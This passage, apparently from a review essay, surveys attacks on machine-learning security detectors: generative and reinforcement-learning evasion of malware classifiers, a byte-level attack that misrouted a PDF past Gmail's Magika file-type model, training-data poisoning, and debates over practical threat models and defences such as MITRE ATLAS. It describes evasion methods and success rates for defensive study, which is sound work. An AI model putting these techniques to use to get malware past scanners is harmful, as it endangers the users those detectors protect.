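That conclusion went well beyond the experiment. Hu and Tan altered lists of 160 numbers and did not rebuild any programs from them. They also assumed the attacker knew the features in advance, which Anderson and colleagues call a notable limitation. Later tests of MalGAN by Podschwadt and Takabi had mixed results. It evaded the detector 77% of the time on the collection of 398 apps but never on the larger one. There, the detector did slightly better on the altered malware, even though MalGAN had changed an average of 227 of the 500 features. Podschwadt and Takabi thought more complex networks might have made the attack more effective.

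*Learning to Look Benign* (2026) describes a more recent generative attack that also adds functions without removing any. It identifies the type of harmless program that each piece of malware already resembles, then makes the malware look more like that type. Adding 20 functions reduced the share of malware that a detector caught from 87.5% to 30%. This work has an advantage over MalGAN's original tests because the researchers also altered real files and uploaded them to VirusTotal, where on average 54.5% fewer products flagged them. But the dataset had only 3,799 programs, and the detector missed one malicious program in eight even before the attack.

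### Learning from the detector's verdicts

Reinforcement learning suits an attacker who can see only whether the detector flags a file. A program called an agent repeatedly changes a malware file, examines the result after each change, and receives a reward if the detector labels the file harmless. Over thousands of attempts, it learns a policy, a rule for choosing the next change, which it can apply to malware it did not train on.

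Anderson and colleagues pioneered this approach for Windows malware. They let the agent make up to ten changes to each file, and it evaded a decision-tree detector with 10% to 24% of new files, depending on the type of malware. Random changes succeeded with 9% to 23%, so the agent had learned very little. Retraining the detector on evasive ransomware reduced the agent's success rate with ransomware from 12% to 8%. This small gain is hard to interpret because the software that altered the files left recognisable traces, which the detector may have learned to spot instead of the malware.

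Eight years later the approach was far more effective. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to evade seven Android malware detectors from academic research. The agent could add code from harmless apps to the malware and query the target detector up to 20 times per app, receiving only a verdict of malicious or harmless. It had practised on a substitute detector, which might differ from the target in design, features and the age of its training data. Across 1,764 combinations of substitute and target, the agent evaded the target 78.8% of the time. When the substitute and target had the same design and features, the rate was 96.6%, and the agent needed fewer than four queries per app on average.

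The most important result for this view is that an agent's experience attacking one detector helped it evade another, even where the detectors' boundaries differed. When McFadden and colleagues tried an ordinary transfer attack, 43.3% of the files their agent had made against the substitute evaded the target. When the same agent worked on the target directly and responded to its verdicts, the success rate was 78.8%. The ordinary attack used finished files, which depended on the two detectors having similar boundaries.

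The agent also succeeded more often when the malware was newer than the target's training data. It succeeded 70.0% of the time with malware from the same year as the training data, about 79% with malware from the following year, and 95.4% with malware from three years later. A company that doesn't update its detector makes evasion easier, even if the attacker's methods stay the same.

McFadden and colleagues also measured how much of this success came from learning. An agent that made the same kinds of changes at random evaded the targets 59.4% of the time, so learning added about 19 percentage points. The rest came from having good changes to choose from. The totals should also be read with caution because the researchers calculated how each piece of added code would alter the features, ran the attacks on those features, and tested no commercial products. The detectors were also weak before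 the attacks, misclassifying 63.8% of unaltered malware from 2022. The evasion rates cover only malware that all seven detectors had caught.

Adversarial training helped a great deal in these tests, but mainly against the kinds of change used in training. After training against a white-box version of the agent, the detectors let through 9.9% of that agent's attempts and 16.3% of those from a rival attack. McFadden and colleagues then repeated the training with only half of the possible changes. The agent succeeded 8.7% of the time when limited to the same half, and 91.3% of the time when it could use them all.

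### From research models to commercial products

Attackers gain most when a file built to evade a freely available model also evades the products their victims use. Demetrio and colleagues altered one sample of the Petya ransomware until it evaded a decision-tree model, then uploaded it to VirusTotal. The number of products that detected it fell from 59 to 40, although the researchers had not tailored the changes to any of those products.

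A single sample is weak evidence of how often this happens, and results from larger tests vary widely. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) and *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* collect results from earlier work. The table gives the developers' own figures for three attacks that use reinforcement learning.

| Attack | Success against research models | Success against commercial products |
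|---|---|---|
| Adds harmless content and makes small edits to the file | 74% to 98% | 32% to 48% |
| Designed to keep every altered file working | 54% against the model it trained on, 11% against another | 2% on average |
| More recent, with a wider choice of changes | 99% | 93% and 99% (two products) |

The last row is the best published support for the claim that evasion transfers to commercial software, but it covers only two unnamed products, and independent use of the same attack produced weaker results. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* used the attack alongside four others and kept the best version of each file. Of the malware in one collection that an older EMBER model had caught, 98.4% now evaded it. Most of the ten leading antivirus products tested resisted the same files, and the attacks had relatively little success against the newer EMBER2024 model.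 The researchers had adapted the attack software and replaced one of its components, so their results may understate what the attack can do. The test may also understate the products' defenses, because the antivirus versions on VirusTotal may lack protections that paying customers get, such as running a suspicious file in the cloud.

Other tests fall between these extremes. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024) reports an attack that changes a program's structure by inserting instructions that do nothing. In a test with 1,000 pieces of malware, it succeeded more than 30% of the time against four of five antivirus products. *PhantomCall* (2026) retested the same attack, whose files got past three commercial engines 15% to 16% of the time. *PhantomCall*'s own attack succeeded 14% to 18% of the time. The two studies may have used different products and settings, so the lower rates don't prove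 that antivirus software had improved. Even at a 15% success rate, an attacker who sends out thousands of files gets hundreds of them past the scanner.

Machine learning is less clearly successful at producing attacks that transfer to other detectors. When Anderson and colleagues uploaded their general malware samples to VirusTotal, the median number of products that detected a file fell from 54 out of 65 to 26 after the agent's changes, and to 16 after random changes. The attack in the table that averaged 2% against commercial products reached nearly 12% when it chose its changes at random. An agent that trains against one model may learn peculiarities of that model that don't help against another. Random changes need no machine learning, and their success is consistent with the rival claim that real attackers use simpler methods.

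An attacker who trains against the product itself does not need the attack to transfer from another model. Tom's Hardware's *AI malware can now evade Microsoft Defender* reported in 2025 that a researcher at the security firm Outflank had spent three months and about $1,500 training an open-source language model to write malware that completely bypassed Microsoft Defender for Endpoint about 8% of the time. A low success rate matters less when each attempt is cheap and the attacker can discard the failures in private, but if the product reports suspicious files to its maker, every failed attempt may help the defender.

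### How a misrouted attachment could get through Gmail

Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence from a working system in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*. They attacked the model that Gmail's malware scanner uses to identify an attachment's file type. The researchers worked at Google and Google DeepMind and had the Gmail team's permission.

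Gmail first runs a fast scan for signatures, which are patterns from known malware, because running the most thorough scanners on every attachment would be too slow and expensive. If the fast scan finds nothing, one or more routers identify the file's type and send it to a scanner that specialises in that type, such as PDF documents or Windows programs. One of these routers is Magika, a neural network that Google has also released as open-source software. Google says Magika's accuracy allowed specialised scanners for malicious documents to examine 11% more files.

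The whole system depends on Magika sending each file to the right scanner. If Magika labels a malicious PDF as a Windows program, the file goes to a scanner built for a different file type. The attacker can then avoid the PDF scanner, which is difficult to defeat, by fooling Magika, which was not designed to withstand attack. Magika's developers said so when they released it, and invited people to send them adversarial examples.

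Magika was particularly exposed for two reasons. It reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, however large the file is, so altering a handful of bytes can strongly affect its output. Gmail was also using the same version that Google had published, so anyone could download the model and compute its gradients, which made a white-box attack on Gmail's router possible.

Nasr and colleagues used the gradients to find the most influential bytes, tried replacements and kept whichever worked best. When they didn't require the file to still open, changing five bytes fooled Magika about 90% of the time. They then changed only the parts of a file that don't affect how it works, and tested seven common formats, including PDF, Word, ZIP and JavaScript. Changing 13 bytes achieved a 90% success rate in every format, and changing more achieved 100%. The files in their final demonstration were the only ones they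 checked to confirm that the malicious function still worked.

These percentages measure success against Magika, and the study gives no rate for Gmail as a whole. The evidence for the full pipeline is one demonstration. The researchers chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus scanners did not recognise, so that the signature scan would not stop it. They altered the file so that Magika and the older file-type checks used alongside it would misidentify it. They also had to remove ".pdf" from the file's name, because Gmail appeared to send anything with that ending to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's result. Gmail then delivered the file to a second account they controlled.

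The missing file extension makes the attack less useful to a criminal. The PDF still opened normally on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, but on other systems the attacker might have to persuade the victim to rename the file. Gmail's other rules therefore still provided some protection. The demonstration showed that someone who could already get past those rules could use Magika's weakness to keep the file away from the scanner most likely to catch it.

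### The defence that Gmail adopted

Google wanted to keep publishing Magika without giving attackers a copy of the model that protects Gmail, so Nasr and colleagues looked for a private version that would resist attacks developed against the public one. Retraining the model from a different random starting point reduced the success rate of a 10-byte attack from 90% to 35%. But an attacker could raise the rate again by training several substitute models and looking for changes that fooled all of them at once. Altering the network's design, or the selection of bytes it reads, made the attack harder but did not stop a determined attacker.

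Adversarial training had a different drawback, a loss of accuracy on ordinary files. When Nasr and colleagues trained the model to resist changes of up to 10 bytes, its accuracy on these files fell from 99% to 97%, and when they trained it to resist up to 15, accuracy fell below 90%. Even a small loss affects many people when a mail service handles billions of messages. The training also gave little protection against attackers who changed more bytes than it covered.

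Their solution scrambles the file's bytes with a secret key before the model reads them. It uses one round of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used cipher that normally applies many rounds. One round mixes the bytes enough that a change which works under one key has an unpredictable effect under another. When the researchers added more rounds, accuracy dropped significantly because the extra mixing destroyed patterns the model needs. Scrambling takes less than a microsecond per file.

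Nasr and colleagues tested the defence against an attacker who knew everything about how it worked except the key, and who had the resources to train 512 substitute models with their own keys. By changing 50 bytes, this attacker fooled the protected model 20% of the time. Google has since deployed the defence in Gmail. It removes the advantage attackers got from the published model, but it would not stop someone who obtained the key or could send the real system an enormous number of test files. As they acknowledge, the number of changed bytes is an imperfect measure of effort, since a motivated attacker may be willing to change more.

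Other security products may have similar weak points, because many of them also save their slowest checks for doubtful files. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, studied this by building a pipeline that checks signatures first. A model then examines the file without running it, settles the cases where it is confident, and passes the rest to a slower model that analyses the program's behaviour. If attackers can make a file look clearly harmless to the middle stage, it never reaches the last one. Ponte and colleagues found that the filtering saved computing time but also gave attackers more opportunity to evade detection, and that attackers did better the more they knew about the early stages.

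The same study gives a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from attacks on single models, since an earlier stage may catch a file altered to fool a later one. In these experiments, material copied from harmless programs could match a malware signature, so a change meant to deceive the learned model might get the file detected. The attacker then has to find changes that evade both stages, which Ponte and colleagues also simulated.

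### Poisoning the training data

Poisoning could give an attacker a more lasting advantage than evasion, because it changes what the detector learns, while evasion has to succeed again with each new file. Malware detectors need regular retraining on far more new files than people could label by hand, and many datasets rely on the verdicts of existing antivirus products. The collection that McFadden and colleagues used, for example, counts an app as malicious if at least two products on VirusTotal detect it. Malware that evades nearly all of those products could enter such a training set labeled as harmless.

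*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* shows that a few wrong labels can badly weaken a malware classifier. The researchers altered malware to evade detection, labelled all of it incorrectly and added it to a classifier's training data, where it made up 0.5% of the total. After retraining, the evasion rate for this kind of malware rose from 26.1% to 92.8%.

A likely explanation is that automated attacks leave similar traces in all the files they alter. If the training data labels those files harmless, the classifier learns to associate the traces with harmless files and then misses other malware that carries them. Anderson and colleagues had worried about the opposite error, in which a detector learns to treat traces of editing as a sign of malware.

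The researchers ran the experiment in a laboratory and controlled the labels. An outside attacker would have to get enough altered files into a security company's collection and have the company label them as harmless, and the experiment tested neither step.

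## The case that simpler attacks and ordinary controls matter more

Automated evasion and poisoning take time, skill and some access to the target. A criminal who can get a phishing page past a detector by blurring a logo has little reason to try anything more sophisticated. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) give the standard statement of this view in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They worked at two universities and at Meta, Norton and the security firm Robust Intelligence, and two of them, Anderson and Pierazzi, had led research on attacks against malware detectors. The idea grew out of a July 2022 seminar where people from industry repeatedly said that "real attackers guess".

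Apruzzese and colleagues accept that attackers deceive models, but claim that attackers use simple tricks to do it, while researchers concentrate on sophisticated methods such as following gradients. A simple trick that fools a model is still adversarial machine learning (C2 in Schröer and colleagues' scheme), so the dispute is mostly about which attacks defenders should spend money to stop.

### Three cases from industry

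Apruzzese and colleagues described four layers in Facebook's defence against spam. The automation layer looked for bots and scripts, and so blocked the rapid, repeated queries that many black-box attacks need. The access layer checked whether an account had legitimately obtained the right to post, because most abuse came from fake or stolen accounts. The activity layer looked for unusual behaviour, such as posting too fast. Only the application layer analysed the content itself, using the kind of neural network that researchers usually attack.

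A blocked spammer could not tell which layer was responsible, and the same post might bring a ban, a removal or no immediate response. In the usual laboratory set-up, by contrast, a single classifier returns its result at once. The case study explains why this design made the system hard to attack, but it gives no figures for how much spam each layer stopped.

To find evidence of what attackers do, the researchers first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They then asked a security company for the logs of its phishing detector, which used several image classifiers to recognise logos and login forms. They limited this search to the 40 sites phishers imitated most in July 2022. The detector analysed hundreds of thousands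 of pages that month and gave uncertain results for 9,174, which it passed to human analysts.

Two of the researchers went through 4,600 of these pages to find 100 that might be adversarial. The rest had confused the detector because they looked unlike its training data, for example because a company had a new logo. Of the 100 pages, 25 altered the style of the company's name, 23 blurred the logo and 20 cropped it. Some left out the name or logo altogether. None of these tricks requires computing a model's gradients, and phishers had used similar ones against text-recognition software for decades.

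The sample has a serious gap because it contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. The most successful evasions would be pages that the detector confidently passed as harmless, and those would never have reached the analysts. It is also hard to infer from a finished page how it was made, and the researchers concede that only the attacker could say for certain. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* released the 100 pages, and a follow-up that used them, *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), repeats this caution.

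In the remaining case, a 2021 contest, contestants received ten phishing pages and had to alter the code of each so that seven detectors scored it below 0.1 for phishing, while the page looked the same to a visitor. They had 42 days, and ties went to whoever sent the detectors the fewest queries. Four teams evaded every detector with every page, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries.

Researchers often measure the effort behind an attack by its number of queries, and the winners used the fewest. But the winners were two Kaspersky scientists who finished on the last day, while the third-placed contestant, working alone, had finished on day 12. Both entries relied on expert knowledge of web pages. The fourth team probably automated its attack, which would have used many queries and little labour. The contest therefore shows that expertise can replace automated search, but also that automated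 search works. Days elapsed are a rough measure of effort too, since the winners submitted nothing until day 31 and said they had waited to see how others did. All the contestants also saw exact scores, which a real phisher normally would not.

### The cheapest route that works

The economic argument assumes that any defence will fail against an attacker with enough resources. A defence is meant to raise the attacker's costs, but it also has costs for the defender. Attackers go ahead only if they expect to gain more than they spend, and they choose the cheapest method that works. Hardening a phishing detector against gradient attacks is therefore a poor investment if attackers can still get a page past it by blurring a logo.

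In a 2022 exchange that Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that finding an evasive change takes little effort compared with engineering a tool that produces varied attacks with no common trace. He bet that if somebody used most of the published attacks at scale, Sophos would block them within hours and the attacker would have to rewrite the tool. Battista Biggio, a leading researcher on such attacks, had argued earlier in the exchange that they were still useful for finding blind spots and showing that models had not learned what people expected.

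Apruzzese and colleagues think both sides had a point, because Berlin meant mass attacks and researchers usually imagine subtle ones. The argument is weaker for targeted attacks, because a spy who needs to get one file to one victim does not send enough files to reveal a pattern and can spend far more on that file than a spammer can.

Research papers did little to help companies compare costs. Apruzzese and colleagues examined all 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 63% used images as test data, and only 5% considered malware, phishing or intrusion detection. One in five experimented on a real system. According to the slides for the 2023 presentation, only three papers gave a price for an attack or defence, and none counted human labour. The gap between testing single models and testing whole products remained in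 2025, when Roh, Jeon and colleagues found no earlier study that had tested phishing detectors from end to end in a practical setting.

### How much access attackers have

An attack also takes more work if the attacker must first break in to reach the model or its data. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) compares the assumptions behind six kinds of attack with what 271 people who work with AI said about their own systems. The researchers recruited participants between April and July 2023 through personal contacts, social media and professional groups. About half had models in production. The percentages below are shares of all participants, including those who skipped a question.

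| Attack | Common assumption in research | What participants reported |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | The attacker alters 10% to 30% of the training data | Under 10.7% drew that share of their data from public sources |
| Backdoor | The attacker can alter training data and later submit inputs | 4.7% let outsiders do both |
| Evasion | Full access to the model, or 100 to 1,000 queries | 4.1% gave access to model and inputs; 4.8% allowed that many queries |
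| Model stealing | 100 to 100,000 queries | 12.2% allowed a number in that range |
| Membership inference (learning whether a record was in the training data) | The attacker submits inputs and sees outputs | 37.3% allowed both |
| Attribute inference (learning sensitive properties of the training data) | Access to the model's internal weights | 7.7% had made the model public |

The assumptions that failed were mostly about how much access attackers have. Researchers tended to study moderate access, while real systems tended to allow either very little or a lot. Among participants, 36.5% allowed outsiders no queries, 15.5% allowed fewer than 100, and 15.6% set no limit. Most participants also took either very little or a great deal of their training data from public sources.

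However, a rare range does not make an attack impossible. An attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a system that allows a million, and about 24% of participants allowed at least 1,000. Grosse and colleagues still conclude that all six attacks are relevant in practice. Nearly half the participants adapted models made by others, which gives an attacker a way in without touching the company's own data.

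The sample also covers all kinds of AI, and only 13.7% of participants worked for cybersecurity companies. Low figures for outside access are weak evidence about antivirus programs, which anyone can buy and test at home. The assumption about queries is also outdated, since the agent McFadden and colleagues built in 2026 used at most 20 per app.

Some published attacks assume access that would make the attack unnecessary. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, cite a 2023 attack on a model that flags hospital staff who open patients' records without good reason. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who knows the model and at least part of the week's access log. Eykholt and colleagues put that part at 30%, or 24,749 entries, but a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of only about 140. Someone in the IT department might be able to see the rest, but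 could probably bypass the detector altogether. This is a single example chosen by critics, though they consider it typical.

### When a hardened model is worth the cost

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) turn the economic argument into a calculation for the defender. Training a "robust" model, one that an attacker cannot easily mislead, can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as training a standard one, and the robust model is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs.

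Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, z the accuracy lost by hardening it, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ. Leaving aside the cost of training, the two models break even when

cₐp(A − z) = cₙ(1 − p)z

The left side is the cost hardening saves on attacks, and the right side is the cost it adds in ordinary errors. If both kinds of error cost the same, this reduces to z = Ap. For a model that is 95% accurate and faces attacks in 1% of cases, the hardened version must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build a hardened model.

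The result depends heavily on the assumption of equal costs. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, a hardened model breaks even under the same formula at 86.3% accuracy, a loss of 8.7 percentage points. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, as when a fraudster moves a loan beyond the reach of the courts. The formula also favors hardening, because it assumes that every attack beats the ordinary model and that the hardened model is as accurate on attacks as on everything else. Using the formula also requires knowing p, and few companies do.

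Raff and colleagues argue that p is usually small by reviewing eight supposedly real attacks, most of them from a catalogue kept by MITRE, the organisation behind ATT&CK. They discount a case if the attacker had an easier way to the same goal, if the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wants, or if ordinary security could largely have prevented it. They also discount experiments on curated data, academics' non-malicious tests on live systems, and weaknesses that outsiders reported so the company could fix them.

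Several cases look weak under this scrutiny. In one, a printed patch stuck to a hat hides the wearer from face recognition, but any guard would notice it. In another, researchers copied a translation service for one pair of languages. The service offered more than 100 languages, so a thief would have to repeat the attack over 5,000 times to cover every pair, and could just as reasonably build a competing service.

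Other exclusions are harder to defend. Criminals in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a tax office's face recognition and took $77 million. Raff and colleagues object that better identity checks would have mitigated the attack, but that doesn't make it less real. They also left out attacks that people carried out entirely by hand, such as the one on Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and began posting racist messages after they fed it some. That attack was poisoning that took little effort, and cases like it should count in any estimate of how often attackers corrupt models.

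### Controls outside the model

In their 2025 revision, Raff and colleagues still recommend that most organisations begin with measures that do not change the model. These measures take some staff time and inconvenience users, but their effects are easier to predict than those of hardening the model.

The simplest control is to limit access to the model. A service can require a credit card or a security key before it answers queries, and can return only "match" or "no match" instead of a score. Hand-written rules can also limit when the model's prediction is used. Regular retraining helps too, because an attack prepared against an older version of the model may fail against the current one.

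Monitoring means checking a random sample of the model's decisions by hand and looking into customers whose behaviour makes no sense, such as a user in France who tests a translation service in many languages but never in French. Eykholt and colleagues add that attackers usually have to probe a model before they can fool it, which looks very different from normal use. In their tests, simple detection techniques stopped existing attacks before they began, although they warn that the techniques may not suit every application. Defence research had largely ignored detecting such probing, and all 31 evasion defences in IBM's open-source toolbox either altered the model or filtered its inputs.

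To counter poisoning, Raff and colleagues suggest digitally signing each training example and its label, so that a company can detect later tampering and restore an earlier, clean version of the data. People should also review new data and approve each new version of the model, which would probably have spared Microsoft the embarrassment of its Tay chatbot.

These controls have gaps that matter especially for security products. Monitoring cannot detect an attacker who experiments on their own copy of the model. A signature protects a label from later changes, but if antivirus products have already mistaken a malicious file for a harmless one, the signature preserves the wrong label. Raff and colleagues concede that Cylance is another exception. Researchers evaded its scanner by adding text from harmless programs to malicious files. Because home users could install the product, anyone could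 study it, and hardening the model was one of the few workable defenses. The same reasoning applies to other scanners sold to the public. Raff and colleagues also advise governments, banks and companies that supply models to others to take robustness seriously.

### Attacks that go unnoticed

A successful evasion attack often triggers no alarm and goes unreported, so few cases may be known because detection is poor. Those who think simpler attacks matter more reply that attackers have no reason to use harder methods while simple ones work. This is a sensible inference about motives, but Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they cannot prove it. They call for forensic tools that could show whether an attacker calculated a change or guessed it.

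The random audits that Raff and colleagues propose would at least let reviewers estimate an upper limit on how common attacks are. If reviewers check 3,000 randomly chosen decisions and find no attacks, they can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than about 0.1% of the total, assuming they would recognise an attack. On a service that handles a million files a day, 0.1% would still be 1,000 files.

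Surveys of practitioners are weaker evidence, because people cannot worry about a threat they have never heard of. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 28 companies in which most participants did not know how to respond to attacks on models, and a 2021 study in which developers admitted they had never thought about securing their models. These answers show that companies gave the threat low priority, perhaps because they knew little about it, but they do not reliably indicate how large the threat is.

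*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this objection. The researchers surveyed 12 professionals and found that concern about attacks on models was associated with security education (p = 0.017, where p is the probability of so strong an association arising by chance) and security work experience (p = 0.035). Education and work experience in machine learning showed no significant association. With six comparisons and 12 people, neither security result would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests, so this is weak evidence at best. The researchers recruited some participants at a 2023 conference, so the answers may be older than the publication date suggests.

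In the academic half of the study, students at Carnegie Mellon University tried two hacking exercises that involved poisoning a model's training data. The exercises raised the students' interest in the subject, which is useful to teachers but is not evidence of how often such attacks occur.

Lack of awareness does not fully explain why practitioners put other threats first. Berlin's team at Sophos did so despite understanding these attacks well. Grosse and colleagues asked mainly about access, which is more factual than concern, and found that participants' knowledge of AI security made no difference to the access they reported.

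### What cheaper AI changes

The economic argument depends on what attacks cost, which can change. By Berlin's account, the engineering was the expensive part of an attack in 2022, and AI has since become much better at writing software. Outflank's researcher spent $1,500 and three months on evading Microsoft Defender. That is still more than it takes to blur a logo, but a criminal group can afford it and can use the resulting model repeatedly.

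Attackers can also get access to a model more easily than the argument assumes. Gmail, for example, was running a file-type model that anyone could download. Nasr and colleagues point out that an attacker can benefit from automation without gradients, by using random trial and error instead.

Proponents of this view can answer that AI makes simple attacks easier as well. An attacker cares about the difference in effort between two routes to the same victim, and a language model that can help build an evasion tool can also write a thousand new phishing pages. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still holds that changes made without any knowledge of the model are the most practical way to evade network intrusion detectors, but it bases this claim on earlier work by Apruzzese and others, not on new observations of attackers.

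Raff and colleagues expect that attacking the model will eventually become the easiest route if companies improve only their ordinary security. They therefore argue that robustness belongs in long-term plans, even where it is not worth buying today. They give no date for this change, and surveys from 2022 and 2023 cannot provide one. Records of recent incidents are a better guide to whether attackers have begun to switch.

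## The case for joining detection and mitigation in one framework

Limiting queries, auditing decisions and signing training data are separate measures, and someone has to choose between them when an attack begins. Supporters of unified defence want that choice built into the design, so that the system that detects an attack also identifies its type and selects the response. Several surveys call for this kind of integration. But researchers use "unified framework" for three things: a shared vocabulary for attacks, a catalogue that links attacks to defences, and a working system that detects an attack and changes its behaviour in response. The success of a vocabulary or catalogue is not evidence that a working system would stop more attacks.

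### A shared vocabulary

The NIST taxonomy gives each attack a name, a definition and an identifier. The 2025 edition divides attacks first by type of system (predictive or generative AI) and then by the attacker's objective, such as disrupting a service or extracting private data. Kiribuchi and colleagues drew heavily on it for their own guide but criticise its overlaps. Model poisoning has three identifiers, and "indirect prompt injection" and "misaligned outputs" describe identical attacks under different objectives. Two companies could therefore record the same incident under different identifiers.

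MITRE's ATLAS is a counterpart to ATT&CK for attacks on AI systems. It lists attackers' goals, called tactics, and the techniques for reaching them, with mitigations and case studies. One tactic, defence evasion, is avoiding detection by AI-enabled security software, such as malware detectors. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) counts 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies in the autumn 2025 edition. In that edition MITRE also began to grade the evidence for each technique, using "feasible", for instance, for one that has worked in a research setting. Such grades could prevent the confusion between experiments and incidents that weakens some of the surveys.

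ATLAS is growing quickly. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that ATLAS now has monthly releases, and credits a project with 16 companies, which finished a phase in April 2026, with helping to add or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and 10 mitigations. ATT&CK is still much larger. Its October edition for company networks alone has 227 techniques, 479 sub-techniques and 703 detection strategies, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

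Defenders may need both the ATLAS and ATT&CK catalogues for one incident. *AI-Native Closed-Loop Security for 6G-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes an attack on machinery controlled over a mobile network. The attacker breaks in by ordinary means, moves to another machine, uses adversarial machine learning to blind the detector, and disrupts the machinery. No single catalogue covers the whole sequence, so the proposed design combines codes from ATLAS and two parts of ATT&CK. When a detector assigns one of these codes to an attack, the controlling software looks up the matching response plan.

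A plan chosen this way is only as good as the ATT&CK code it is based on. *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) points out that existing detection rules cover only a fraction of ATT&CK's techniques, and that tools relying on those rules cannot attribute new variants. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) cites a 2024 comparison by Virkud and colleagues, in which the rule sets of three products covered about 48% to 55% of the techniques. Two products that covered the same technique did not necessarily cover the same real attacks.

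### Catalogues that link attacks to defences

A defender can use a catalogue of attacks and mitigations to decide what to try. Fazelnia, Khokhlov and Mirakhorli (2022), in *Attacks, Defenses, and Tools*, designed one that links each attack to possible mitigations and each mitigation to the attacks it addresses. They left it to later work to test whether system designers found it useful. Fazelnia, Okutan and Mirakhorli (2022), in *Supporting AI/ML Security Workers through an Adversarial Techniques, Tools, and Common Knowledge*, filled the catalogue with 102 attacks, 65 mitigations and 105 tools from 860 papers. They thought NIST's taxonomy at the time lacked the detail people need in order to act. Their catalogue includes decision trees that help users find techniques suited to their situation, and labels that show whether to apply each mitigation before or after training.

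The reported results of a small user study are promising. But a link in the catalogue means only that a paper proposed a defence against an attack, not that the defence was shown to work. The catalogue also includes no papers from after 2021.

Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, automated much of this work. They assembled 93 threats: 26 from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from research papers. They added 854 software repositories to trace weaknesses in the programs that AI developers use. Agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o searched more than 300 articles and extracted the attacker's techniques, the weaknesses they exploited and the stage of the model's life they affected. The software then matched these to a common set of terms and linked them in a graph. A neural network that learns from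 such links estimated how severe each threat was, and the researchers compared its estimates with published software vulnerabilities and the costs of incidents.

The analysis found threats that ATLAS did not cover, including a way to develop attacks by prompting a model to choose between two inputs. It also found that attackers most often target data collection, training, testing and inference, which make up most of a model's lifecycle. Some of the findings need checking. For example, the summary of results wrongly describes GPT-2 as a convolutional neural network.

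This framework matches known threats to mitigations, such as adversarial training and software updates, which people must then apply. Despite the title, it does not monitor for attacks or respond to them. It therefore does not test a live detector against unseen or adaptive attacks, or compare a joint defence with its separate parts.

### The argument for a working system

One reason to combine detection and response in one system is that attackers combine methods, as Nasr and colleagues did to get a PDF through Gmail. A tool that examines only one step of such an attack may find nothing alarming. Shen and colleagues, cited by Prinos and Brush, analysed about 16,400 detection results from 37 security vendors. They concluded that alerts about single steps do not give a product enough confidence to act, and that products need to connect the steps.

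Researchers tend to build and test defences against one attack method at a time. In McFadden and colleagues' tests, adversarial training gave little protection against kinds of change that it had not covered. A system that recognised the kind of attack could in principle switch to a suitable defence. But a company could also address this gap by training one model on a wider range of attacks, so the argument supports broader defences more clearly than it supports joining detection and mitigation.

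An alert also does not stop the harm unless a response follows. In their first tests, Prinos and Brush ran automated attacks against Microsoft Defender XDR, a commercial product, with no optional protections turned on. Defender detected 96% to 100% of the recorded events but prevented only 0% to 3% of them, and the attacks continued despite the alerts. The detection figures are probably too high, because the records far outnumber the attacker's actions and many may have come from Defender itself.

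Finally, defenders cannot combine separate tools sensibly if nobody can compare them. In *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity*, Ndayipfukamiye, Ding and colleagues (2025) reviewed defences that use generative adversarial networks. Their review, since extended to June 2026, covers 289 publications, of which 231 report original experiments. They found 150 pairs of results that were candidates for a fair comparison, but no pair used both equivalent data preparation and the same split between training and test data. Only 13.4% of the experimental papers removed components one at a time to see which mattered, and no defence in the review had undergone sustained testing in real operation.

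Addressing this last problem requires shared tests, which researchers could adopt without building a joint system. The strongest reason to design detection and response together comes from arithmetic.

### Ten attacks in a million flows

Suppose a network carries 1,000,000 flows (a flow is a record of one exchange between two machines) and 10 of them are attacks. A detector catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless flows. It will produce about 10 true alerts (0.99 × 10 = 9.9) and about 10,000 false ones (0.01 × 999,990 = 9,999.9). In general, the probability that an alert is real is

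P = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

where p is the share of flows that are attacks, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Here P is about 0.001, so roughly one alert in 1,000 is real. The table shows what happens when the defender improves different parts of the system.

| Detector | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
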